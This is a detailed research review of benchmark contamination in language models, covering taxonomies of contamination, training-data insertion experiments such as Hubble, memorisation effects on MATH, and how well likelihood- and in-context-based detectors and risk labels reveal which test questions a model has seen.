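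A ConTAM label shows whether a match seemed to help the model, not whether the model saw the question in training. With the most lenient settings, up to about 90 percent of the questions in some mathematics and programming tests had matches in the Pythia corpus, but the Pythia models showed no significant gain. ConTAM treats such matches as false alarms. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen those questions and been too weak to benefit.

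The method also can't prove that the matches caused a gain. Models may do better on flagged questions because these are about well-known subjects and are easier. Researchers would have to train models with and without the questions to establish the cause. The estimated gains are also probably somewhat too high, because choosing the threshold with the strongest effect tends to exaggerate that effect.

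All seven models are from 2023 and had completed only the first stage of training. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on current frontier systems without access to those systems' training data.

### Five types of contamination

Text overlap captures only one way for an answer to reach a model. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five, which they arrange by the precautions that fail to stop them:

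| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any form | The Fermi question with its answer, or a translation of it | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | Published case reports that the authors of a private genetics test used | Track the sources, and write questions that require combining several |
| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | Which gene causes a disease, after scientists have published the discovery | Ask about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff |
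| Distributional | The pattern of the questions | A new word problem that follows a familiar template | Change the names and numbers and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A web search that finds the test and its answers | Block network access and review the record of the run |

Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A private genetics test can still be easy for a model trained on the case reports behind it. Tracking those sources doesn't help if a later article reveals the outcome. Even questions about only recent events can be easy if they follow a pattern the model was trained on.

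Angulo and colleagues reconcile derivative contamination with the idea that learning from a textbook is knowledge by considering what the test claims to measure. Know2Guess tests whether a model knows where Fermi built his reactor, so having read about it is a legitimate way to answer. A genetics test may claim to measure reasoning from evidence, but a model that remembers the conclusion of a case report can answer correctly without reasoning. Under the narrower definition used here, only direct contamination counts, because the other four types don't require the test question or its answer key to be in the training data.

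Acquired contamination can't go in a question's permanent record because it depends on the test run. Suppose two testers give the same model the same question. One blocks the internet and the other lets the model search and find the answer file, so only the second result is contaminated. Test writers therefore can't guarantee that later runs will be clean, and whoever publishes a score has to report the conditions. In Know2Guess, Meng and colleagues allowed no search or other tools, so the models had no obvious way to look up an answer.

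Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form to accompany each published score. For each type of contamination, the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". In one of their examples, the tester blocked network access and reviewed the transcripts but had no independent evidence that the block worked, so the form's rules require "unknown" for acquired contamination.

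### How consistently people apply the five types

Angulo and colleagues tested the five types by having two coders who hadn't helped design the types examine 41 documents. These were research papers on benchmarks, third-party evaluations, and system cards, which are reports that developers publish about their models. For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded whether the document described a control for each type fully, partly, or not at all. They could also mark a type as not applicable.

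The main analysis covers 29 documents. It uses a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "full" and "partial" less than one between "full" and "absent".

| Type | Documents with the same code | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 55% | 0.24 |

These values are low. When one coder repeated five documents, that coder's kappa with their own earlier codes was 0.84.

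The two kappas of zero are weak evidence of poor coding. Documents rarely mention derivative or distributional contamination, so the coders nearly always recorded "absent". If one coder marks every document "absent", kappa is zero no matter how often the other coder agrees. The coders may well be able to recognise these controls, but too few documents mentioned them to test this.

The coders really did disagree about acquired contamination. In 10 of the 18 disputed cases, they disagreed about whether this type applied at all. One coder, for example, marked it as not applicable to several tests in which the model could clearly reach outside resources. Angulo and colleagues have since written a more explicit rule, but they haven't tested it.

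The coders judged what documents disclosed, not whether particular questions were contaminated, so these figures don't measure how reliable question labels are. But they suggest that written definitions alone won't make two labellers agree. Labellers would also need a fixed procedure, such as a stated overlap score and threshold.

The study also shows that developers disclose little about recent models. None of the 12 system cards mentioned a check for direct contamination of the score that the coders examined, though a card may describe checks for other scores. Of the 19 benchmark papers in the final results, 37 percent mentioned such a check. No document covered all five types.

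### Should testers publish every question and response?

Outsiders could investigate contamination more easily if testers published the result for each question, not just the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues this should be normal practice. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions. Each record can include the original question, the exact input, the model's settings, its response and the score.

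Results on individual questions can reveal problems that an average score hides. The paper's example is a set of puzzles that ask models to deduce which animal someone is afraid of. Grouping the puzzles by which models solved them produced three clusters that closely matched the correct answers: "sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat". The models' success therefore seems to have depended partly on a preference for certain animals. Similar data could help researchers investigate suspected contamination, and a shared collection could also record when each question became public and who has reported it as contaminated.

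Publishing the questions and responses could give developers more test material to train on, by accident or on purpose. However, the paper argues that developers can't remove test questions from their data unless they know what the questions are. It also suggests limiting access to verified users or delaying release for a fixed period.

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, take the opposite view of plain text. People quickly copy new tests to other websites and datasets, so a developer who removes the original files may still collect the copies. They propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't easily learn from:

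1. The test's authors run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and save some of its internal calculations.
2. They publish these numbers and the answer, but not the text of the question.
3. A tester translates the numbers into a form that suits another model, which then continues as if it had read the question.

The idea works in principle because a model can generate an answer from the saved calculations, while ordinary training requires the question's tokens. But it fails if someone can reconstruct those tokens, which seems hard to prevent. The saved calculations include those from the model's first layer, which stay close to the original tokens, so anyone with the anchor model could run possible tokens through it and look for matches.

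Hiding the text of the questions would also make mistakes harder to find. Li, Zhou and colleagues found the faulty labels in AbstentionBench by reading its questions, which outsiders couldn't have done with numbers alone. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish a sample of the questions as plain text, but outsiders could then check only that sample.

A delayed release seems the more practical compromise for now, although it protects the questions only until they become public. Meng and colleagues, for example, published the Know2Guess questions, answers and model outputs, which lets others check their results. But a future model could train on the "Indigo Beacon" question together with the instruction to abstain, and the question's low-risk tag would then be out of date.

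### What a label should contain

A single word such as "high" doesn't show what someone checked, when they checked it or which models the result covers. A more useful label would have separate fields for these, as in this example for the Fermi question:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject of the label | Exposure to the question, not familiarity with the fact |
| Basis | The question comes from TriviaQA, a public dataset; no search of a training corpus |
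| Date of the check | October 2026 |
| Model or corpus covered | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Result | Unknown |

A label based on text overlap should also give the type of score, the minimum match length and the threshold. Without these, readers can't tell whether two conflicting labels reflect a real disagreement about the question or only different rules.

An "unknown" label is more informative when it comes with a reason. Angulo and colleagues suggest three: nobody reporting the score could verify whether the question was contaminated, nobody has checked, or someone knows but keeps the information confidential. Pythia's training corpus is public, so an "unknown" label would usually mean that nobody has searched the corpus for the question. For most commercial models, only the developer could do that search.

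Know2Guess allows only low, medium and high as tags for contamination risk, so its unanswerable questions are tagged "low" even though nobody assessed their risk. An "unknown" or "not applicable" tag could have marked them as unassessed.

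## What does having seen a question do to a model's answer?

Even a perfect record of which test questions a model saw in training wouldn't show how seeing them affected its answers. The model might have known the answers anyway, or it might have forgotten the questions. Singh and colleagues estimated gains from text overlap, but questions that match a training corpus may also be easier, so those gains may partly reflect easier questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which questions to insert into the training data and comparing the model's results on inserted and uninserted questions.

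### Hubble: inserting questions at random

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, trained open models from scratch. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and learned from 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of size and token count has two versions, one trained on ordinary web text and one on the same text with insertions. The insertions include test questions with their answers, biographies of invented people and passages from books.

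Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each item to insert, from 0 to 256. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one in total. They also dropped any test question that already appeared word for word in the corpus, so the copy counts should be close to exact.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three tests: PopQA (short factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA. The gain seldom extended beyond the inserted text:

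| What the model saw | What the test asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions from a test | Other questions from the same test | Mostly no gain; small gains on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings |
| Reworded MMLU questions | The original questions | Accuracy at chance |
| A WinoGrande sentence in one format | The same sentence in another format | Lower accuracy than on unseen questions |
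| A WinoGrande sentence | An almost identical sentence with the opposite answer | Lower accuracy than on unseen questions |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. A question in this style is "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big", and its twin ends in "too small". A model that has memorised "because the trophy was too big" may also put "trophy" in the twin, where the right answer is "suitcase". This would explain why seeing one sentence lowered accuracy on its twin.

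The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28 percent in a general evaluation. A model that can barely do the test may fail to use reworded questions for that reason alone. The model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54 percent, but Wei and colleagues didn't run the rewording experiment at that scale.

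They also discovered by accident that a question left out of the training data can still be very similar to questions in it. ELLie, a test about sentences with missing words, has groups of questions that share their first sentence. Random assignment had put some questions from a group into the training data and left others out. The models trained on the inserted questions got more than half of the left-out questions right, while the ordinary models got almost none.

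### Remembering an item and knowing a fact

The invented biographies allow a more direct comparison between remembering a text and knowing the facts in it. One describes Dora Sloan, an American diver born in Phoenix, and lists her university, birth date and email address. Wei and colleagues trained some models on identical copies of each biography and others on the same number of rewordings written by GPT-4.1-mini. They then asked the models to pick a missing detail from a list of candidates.

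When the prompt supplied the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on identical copies was right every time, compared with 89 percent of the time for the one trained on rewordings. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better, at least for biographies with many copies. So varied wording prepared a model better for answering a question about the person, though not for completing the text.

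A model that answers "Chicago" only when given the exact wording of the Fermi question has memorized the test item rather than learned a fact it can use elsewhere.

A model may also be able to use some facts from a text but not others. Each biography contained a long identification number. The models could often complete it when the prompt gave the preceding text, but could not produce it from the name alone. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings couldn't generate the personal details in its own words at all, although it could sometimes pick them from a list.

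Wei and colleagues don't report how models responded to reworded PopQA questions after seeing the originals, so it remains open whether a few copies of a question and its answer can teach a model a fact that it can use more widely.

### Long solutions and sampling temperature

In most of the tests in Hubble, the model only has to pick an option or write a few words. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, so a model that relies on memory has many chances to go wrong. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with full solutions.

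Models of 34 to 344 million parameters were trained on corpora that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the entire test. Each combination of size and copy count had its own model. The copies replaced ordinary text, so models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

With up to 10 copies of the test, the models scored about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and the scores collapsed. The highest score they report on the altered versions is 0.04 percent, or two problems out of 5,000.

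These models are far too small to show what would happen in a frontier system. They could solve almost nothing without contamination, so they had little mathematical skill for a remembered solution to improve. A stronger model might learn a method from the same solution and apply it to new numbers.

The copy counts don't carry over to larger models either. One hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, which is roughly a fifth of the training data for the smallest model and 2 percent for the largest. They would be about 0.001 percent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3.

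Exposure affected the token probabilities much earlier than it affected the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the models' loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost every model had a lower loss than they estimated an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. They extrapolated that limit from five small models, and part of the drop may come from learning how such solutions are usually written.

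*Sampling temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to its own probabilities. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99 percent. At temperature 0, it reproduces the solution perfectly. At temperature 1, it reproduces 100 tokens without an error 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 400 tokens only 2 percent of the time.

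A model that understands the problem can recover from an unexpected word or write a step differently, but a model that only remembers the text cannot do this once its output differs from that text. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The largest model with 316 copies lost about 45 percent of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

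The risk of a slip isn't really constant, because each remembered token usually makes the next one easier to recall. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as E + A/t^α, where E is a minimum that never goes away and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is then about

P(T) = exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

This gives three patterns:

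- If E is clearly above zero, every token carries some risk, and the chance of success falls exponentially with length.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the risk shrinks too slowly, and the chance still falls towards zero.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk shrinks so fast that the chance levels off, and the model can reproduce even very long solutions.

Higher temperatures act like a lower α, so they can move a model from the last pattern to the one before it. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. That seems premature, since none of their models had real mathematical skill, and they couldn't measure how much the same temperature would reduce it.

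### Why the gain varies so much

Two models that have seen the same question equally often can gain very different amounts from it. In Hubble, the same number of copies had less effect in the 500-billion-token corpus than in the smaller one, and larger models memorised items after fewer copies. Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but when they inserted them all in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had seen them throughout training.

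Later training can also weaken the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more, apparently because the latter forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems. A developer who saw the test results worsen might think the fine-tuning had failed.

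Experiments with larger models usually add the test questions during fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six tests. It averaged 53.3 percent on those tests, compared with 42.5 percent for a second version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. The first version had seen the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, three times but still scored only 40 percent on them, compared with 29 percent for the second. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples and none of the tests, averaged 61.2 percent across the six tests.

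The gain from contamination also depends on the test. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive contamination raised one model's accuracy on MMLU by 4.9 percentage points and another model's accuracy on RepliQA by 78.7 points. RepliQA asks about invented documents, so a model has few other ways to learn the answers. Applying the same correction to all contaminated scores would therefore be badly wrong for some tests.

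### Does exposure make a model more confident?

Researchers sometimes take the effect of seeing a question for granted. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) notes that frontier models have almost certainly seen one of its tests, which dates from 2015, and that this "likely inflates confidence levels". The paper concludes that its findings of overconfidence are conservative. But higher confidence alone would exaggerate overconfidence, so the findings would be conservative only if exposure had raised accuracy by more than it raised confidence.

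Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, measured how confident models were on questions they were known to have seen. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, from the Mistral and Llama 2 families, on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a test newer than either model. They then used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, to compare each model's confidence on each question with its confidence on a rewording that had the same answer.

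The fine-tuned models were significantly more confident on the original wording of questions they had seen than on rewordings of them. They showed no significant difference on questions they hadn't seen, and neither did the models before fine-tuning, so rewording alone doesn't seem to have lowered confidence.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. If the gap in confidence between the two wordings varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average gap of just over one point would be significant with 1,000 questions. The extra confidence may also have been justified, because the models had learned the answers to the original questions. The result shows that exposure can raise a model's confidence on a particular wording, but not that it makes models overconfident.

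### LifeEval and the life tables

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) examined overconfidence directly but had to infer exposure. Their LifeEval test gives a person's sex and current age and asks when the person will die. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from US Social Security Administration life tables and use it as the score.

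The 11 models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, may well have seen these tables in training. Michael and colleagues looked for signs of this in two steps:

1. They searched the models' written reasoning for telltale keywords. This flagged 76 percent of the 8,261 answers, many of which mentioned life tables only in general terms.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 1,846 answers, weak evidence in 2,225 and none in 4,188.

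They then recalculated confidence and scores for the answers with no evidence of memorised tables:

| Models | Answers | Average confidence | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models | All | 66.5% | 52.8% | 13.7 points |
| Six chat models | No evidence of memorised tables | 67.6% | 55.8% | 11.8 points |
| Five reasoning models | All | 53.5% | 54.2% | −0.7 points |
| Five reasoning models | No evidence of memorised tables | 47.2% | 46.5% | 0.7 points |

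All six chat models remained overconfident, so memorised tables can't easily explain their overconfidence. The reasoning models had little overconfidence on average either way. Both groups were still too confident on hard questions relative to easy ones.

The comparison can't show how much exposure changes confidence. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. It could see only what a model wrote, and a model can use a remembered number without citing it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, only 35 to 45 of the 751 answers remained. The questions behind them may have been harder or easier than the rest, and difficulty strongly affects overconfidence. Across all answers, when the models had to be within one year, they averaged 34 percent confidence and scored 10 percent. With 20 years of leeway, they averaged 81 percent confidence and scored 92 percent.

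LifeEval is based on the life tables, but the tables don't contain its questions. If a model has read the tables, that is closer to what Angulo and colleagues call derivative contamination.

### An experiment on abstention

A brief search found no study that inserts questions into training data and then measures whether the model declines to answer them. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring such replies. The other experiments measured accuracy, token probabilities or confidence.

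Having seen a question could plausibly make a model more or less likely to abstain. A model that has memorised the answer may be less likely to abstain, but one trained on many unanswerable questions paired with "I don't know" may abstain on answerable questions that resemble them.

To settle the matter, researchers could take a model that already follows instructions and continue its training on ordinary text with inserted items about invented subjects. They would assign each subject at random to one of four groups, as with the Quellmarsh Observatory here:

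| Inserted text | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often the model abstains without any information |
| Several articles saying that the observatory opened in 1911 | The effect of learning the fact |
| The test question with the answer "1911" | The effect of seeing the test item |
| The test question with the answer "I don't know" | Whether the model learns to abstain, and on which other questions |

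The researchers would vary the number of copies and ask each question in its original wording and in several new ones. They would also ask similar questions about real observatories, to see whether abstention had spread to answerable questions. For each reply, they would record the answer, the stated confidence and any abstention or policy refusal. If the model answered the original wording but abstained on the new ones, it would have memorized the item without learning a fact it could use.

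About 300 subjects per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in abstention from 30 to 20 percent. With four groups, that makes 1,200 subjects for each copy count.

A version that needs less compute is possible with the Hubble models, because Wei and colleagues have published them along with the inserted questions and copy counts. Researchers could give the models with and without insertions the same training in following instructions and abstaining, then compare how often each model abstains on PopQA questions with different copy counts. They would first need to check whether the extra training had erased any of the memorised answers.

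## How well do labels and detectors reveal what a model has seen?

Researchers who insert questions into training data know what their models have seen. Almost everyone else has to rely on risk labels or detectors, and both can mislead if the questions marked as likely seen differ from the rest in subject, difficulty or wording.

### The risk tags in Know2Guess

If the tags in Know2Guess picked out questions that models had seen, the models should do better on high-risk questions than on similar low-risk ones. Meng and colleagues report that Mistral-Small-3.2-24B got 50 percent of the high-risk questions right and 30 percent of the low-risk ones. But FLAN-T5-XL got 2 percent of the high-risk questions right and 45 percent of the low-risk ones, and exposure is unlikely to have made a model that much worse.

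To make the groups more alike, Meng and colleagues matched them on zone, subject area and question type. Within each combination they kept equal numbers of high- and low-risk questions and dropped the rest. They then repeated the comparison with fewer properties matched. The table shows accuracy on high-risk questions minus accuracy on low-risk ones, in percentage points:

| Matched on | Questions per group | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | FLAN-T5-XL |
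|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 531 high, 194 low | +20 | +1 | +16 | −43 |
| Zone | 59 | +42 | −10 | +7 | −80 |
| Subject | 105 | +9 | +9 | +24 | −3 |
| Zone and subject | 10 | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Zone, subject and question type | 10 | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |

With ten questions per group, one answer changes a group's accuracy by ten percentage points, so the last two rows provide very little evidence. An 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise in accuracy from 30 to 40 percent would require about 350 questions per group.

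Mistral's 42 points have a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 51, so chance can't explain them. The likely explanation is *confounding*, which occurs when another factor affects both the label and the result. One such factor here is each question's subject.

FLAN-T5-XL's results show how closely the risk tags follow the subject. The model gave 174 right answers, 156 of them on commonsense questions, but only 10 of the 174 were on high-risk questions, so at least 146 of those commonsense questions have a low or medium tag. Comparing high-risk with low-risk questions therefore largely means comparing other subjects with commonsense. FLAN-T5-XL has a large negative gap because it was good at commonsense and bad at nearly everything else. Mistral has a large positive gap because it was weak at commonsense and much stronger in trivia, science and questions that combine several facts. Both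 gaps shrink to single figures when the groups have the same mix of subjects.

Matching on subject alone leaves another confounder. Meng and colleagues used public salience, or how well known a subject is, both to separate zone A from zone B and to assign the risk tags. High-risk questions may therefore be more common in zone A, where Mistral got 53 percent right, compared with 29 percent in zone B. That imbalance could easily explain Mistral's remaining nine-point gap.

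The obvious remedy is to match on zone and subject together, but few combinations contain both high- and low-risk questions, so only ten questions per group are left. A more elaborate statistical method wouldn't help much, because the benchmark contains too few comparable questions. Qwen3-8B's gap of 24 points is statistically significant in the row for subject, which on its own might strongly suggest contamination. The gap disappears in the matched groups of ten, but those are too small to show whether it was real.

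### FLAN-T5-XL and CommonsenseQA

FLAN-T5-XL answered about nine in ten of the commonsense questions correctly, assuming the test's unanswerable questions are spread evenly across subjects. It got only 18 of the roughly 700 other answerable questions right. The commonsense questions come from CommonsenseQA, and the FLAN-T5 models had extra training on a large collection of existing tasks.

If that collection included CommonsenseQA, the tags would be nearly backwards for this model. It would have been trained on questions of exactly this kind, and perhaps on the same ones, yet most of them are tagged low or medium. The rules of thumb may have given a low tag to a question from a very well-known test because everyday objects are not famous subjects.

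Meng and colleagues don't report what the training collection contained or which part of CommonsenseQA they used, so this remains possible. The answer format could also explain some of the result. Their published commonsense example lists answer options, unlike their medical example, and copying an option may be easier for a small model than producing an answer that matches the answer key exactly. FLAN-T5-Large, from the same family, got only 26 commonsense questions right, so the format matters for these models. The question records include source identifiers, so someone could compare the questions with the training collection.

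### Five ways to look for exposure

Detectors use the model's behaviour and don't require its training data. Most of them do require token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

| Method | What the tester compares | Sign of exposure | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | The probabilities of the tokens in a question | Few surprising tokens | One question |
| Question order | The published order of the questions and random orders | The model finds the published order more probable | A whole benchmark |
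| Completion | The model's continuation of part of a question and the real ending | A close match | One question, though testers often average the results |
| In-context example | Token probabilities with and without another question from the same benchmark in front | The extra question lowers the probabilities | A whole benchmark |
| Truncated reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning on original questions and altered copies | Higher accuracy on the originals | A whole benchmark |

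**Likelihood scores.** The simplest score is the average log-probability of a question's tokens. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent, because a text the model has seen should contain few tokens with very low probability. In "Where was the first nuclear reactor built, by Enrico Fermi?", the comma is unusual, so a model that assigns it a high probability may have seen this wording before. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how predictable each position is for the model.

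**Question order.** A model that has never seen a test file should have no tendency to give the published order of its questions a higher probability than a random order. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared the published order with 10,000 random ones for models that answer questions about medical images. If every random order is less probable than the published one, the p-value is 1/10,001.

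The published order can also have a pattern that any model would pick up. PathVQA, for example, groups its questions by the microscope slide they came from. One suspected model preferred the published order, but so did BLIP-2, an older model that Xu and colleagues used as a control because it had no medical training. On OmniMedVQA, all five suspected models preferred the published order and BLIP-2 didn't, which is much better evidence of exposure.

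A completion test, which checks whether a model can reproduce the rest of a question from its opening, can miss a model that learned the question in different words. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40 percent of mathematics questions and sampled 16 continuations of each. They scored the best continuation by its overlap with the real text, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.55 for the original GSM8K questions and 0.21 for paraphrased ones.

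**In-context examples.** The method CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, has three steps:

1. Measure the average log-probability of a question's tokens.
2. Put another question from the same dataset in front and measure it again.
3. Repeat this for the other questions and report the share for which the log-probability fell.

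The extra question usually helps a model with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the model what to expect. With a familiar dataset, it adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. Fine-tuning models on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90 percent. Most unseen datasets score below 20 percent, but some reach 60 percent.

Lan and colleagues' method truncates a model's reasoning, so the model must give its final answer immediately. If a problem asks about 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, the tester also asks a reworded version with 52 cars and 78 motorcycles, which should be about equally hard. A model that does much better on the original numbers has probably memorised a link from the question to the answer. Full reasoning can hide this difference, because the model may then solve both versions.

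This method needs only the model's answers, so testers can use it on closed models. However, they can't rule out that a closed model reasoned in text that its developer hides. The altered copies must also be as hard as the originals, and there is no obvious way to change the numbers in the question about Fermi's reactor.

### Likelihood scores on a single question

The Hubble models, with their known insertions, provide a good test of likelihood scores. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. They measured how well four likelihood scores separated inserted questions from others on three benchmarks:

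| Copies in the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.98–1.00 |

With one copy, the scores are barely better than chance. Wei and colleagues also compared the model with its twin that had never seen the insertions, which outsiders can almost never do. Even that comparison reached only 0.53 to 0.56. A single copy leaves very little trace in the token probabilities, so the choice of score is not the only problem.

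### Results in 335 evaluations

Detectors can do very well in their developers' own experiments. Zawalski and colleagues report that CoDeC separates datasets in a model's training data from datasets published later with an AUROC of 0.999. But when they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the CoDeC score also rose for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a type of question, and its developers acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data.

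*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods under more realistic conditions. Across 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, the methods gave the correct result in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60 percent.

One part of the study shows how weak this is. The training data for OLMo 2, an open model, included GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions, and neither part of MMLU or DROP. With three model sizes, that makes 18 sets to check, of which only three had been in the training data:

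| Method | Correct results out of 18 |
|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 13 |
| CoDeC | 9 |
| Always reporting "not seen" | 15 |

Three of the failures for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference were checks the researchers couldn't run because the GSM8K test set was too small. Even so, none of the methods is convincingly better than reporting "not seen" every time.

LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores and compares the suspected questions with ones the model definitely hasn't seen. It correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions at every model size, but it also wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP. A benchmark's training and test questions can differ in style or difficulty, and the method may flag that difference as exposure.

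Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the unseen questions with synthetic text from a generator trained on part of the suspected data. Most benchmarks are too small to train a good generator. In a test with 2,000 examples per set, a classifier using only the words told real text from synthetic text with an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9. The method then got 12 of 32 results right, fewer than the 16 it would have got right by always reporting "not seen". With a generator trained on far more text, the wording of the real and synthetic text became almost indistinguishable, and the method got 23 right.

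CoDeC usually gave higher scores to large training corpora than to test sets, but it gave similar scores to the training and test questions of the same benchmark. That makes it more useful for spotting an unusual model than for deciding which questions the model saw.

The study also covered models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, which don't fully disclose their training data. Gemma 3 was the only model family that LLM Dataset Inference didn't flag on GSM8K's training questions. This may mean Google kept the questions out of the training data, but outsiders can't confirm it.

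### How many questions a detector needs

A detector that is nearly useless on one question can still work on a large benchmark, because small differences add up. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of questions m that a test needs:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen. The *efficacy* e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen questions' scores. The number 2.486 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting real exposure.

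If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.18, and an AUROC of 0.76 to an efficacy of 1. The formula then gives:

| Share of the benchmark seen | Questions needed, AUROC 0.55 | Questions needed, AUROC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 190 | 6 |
| 30% | 2,100 | 70 |
| 10% | 19,000 | 620 |

A test using all 1,080 Know2Guess questions should detect contamination if a model had seen every question once, but it would almost certainly miss it if the model had seen only a tenth of them once. A result of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much contamination the test could have detected.

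These numbers are optimistic. In all nine experiments that passed the researchers' validity checks, the formula recommended too few questions for an 80 percent chance of detection. The number needed was typically about 1.7 times the number recommended. Shihab and colleagues got better results by simulating the planned test, but that requires some questions the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

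Adding near-duplicates doesn't solve the shortage of questions. If a tester asks the Fermi question in four wordings, the results will probably be correlated, so Shihab and colleagues count such a group as one question. They also count repeated answers to the same question only once.

Rewording in the training data also makes exposure harder to detect. Shihab and colleagues continued training a model with 160 million parameters on text that included four copies of each selected question from SQuAD, a reading test. They measured how far those questions stood out from unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference in a model trained without them. The result was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for questions with shuffled words and about zero for the answers alone. The paraphrase group had fewer questions, so the exact gaps between these figures are uncertain.

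### Differences between models that look like contamination

Some detectors compare a model with other models, so they don't need unseen questions. The medical study by Xu and colleagues shows how this can fail. They calculated the model's Min-K%++ score for each question and subtracted the other models' median score. They flagged the model if the result was above 100 for more than 5 percent of the questions.

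Suppose the suspected model scores −30 on a question and three comparison models score −20, −150 and −160. The median of the three is −150, so the difference is 120 and the question counts as suspicious. But the first comparison model scored higher than the suspected model. The suspected model stands out only because the other two comparison models scored low, and they may score low on every question.

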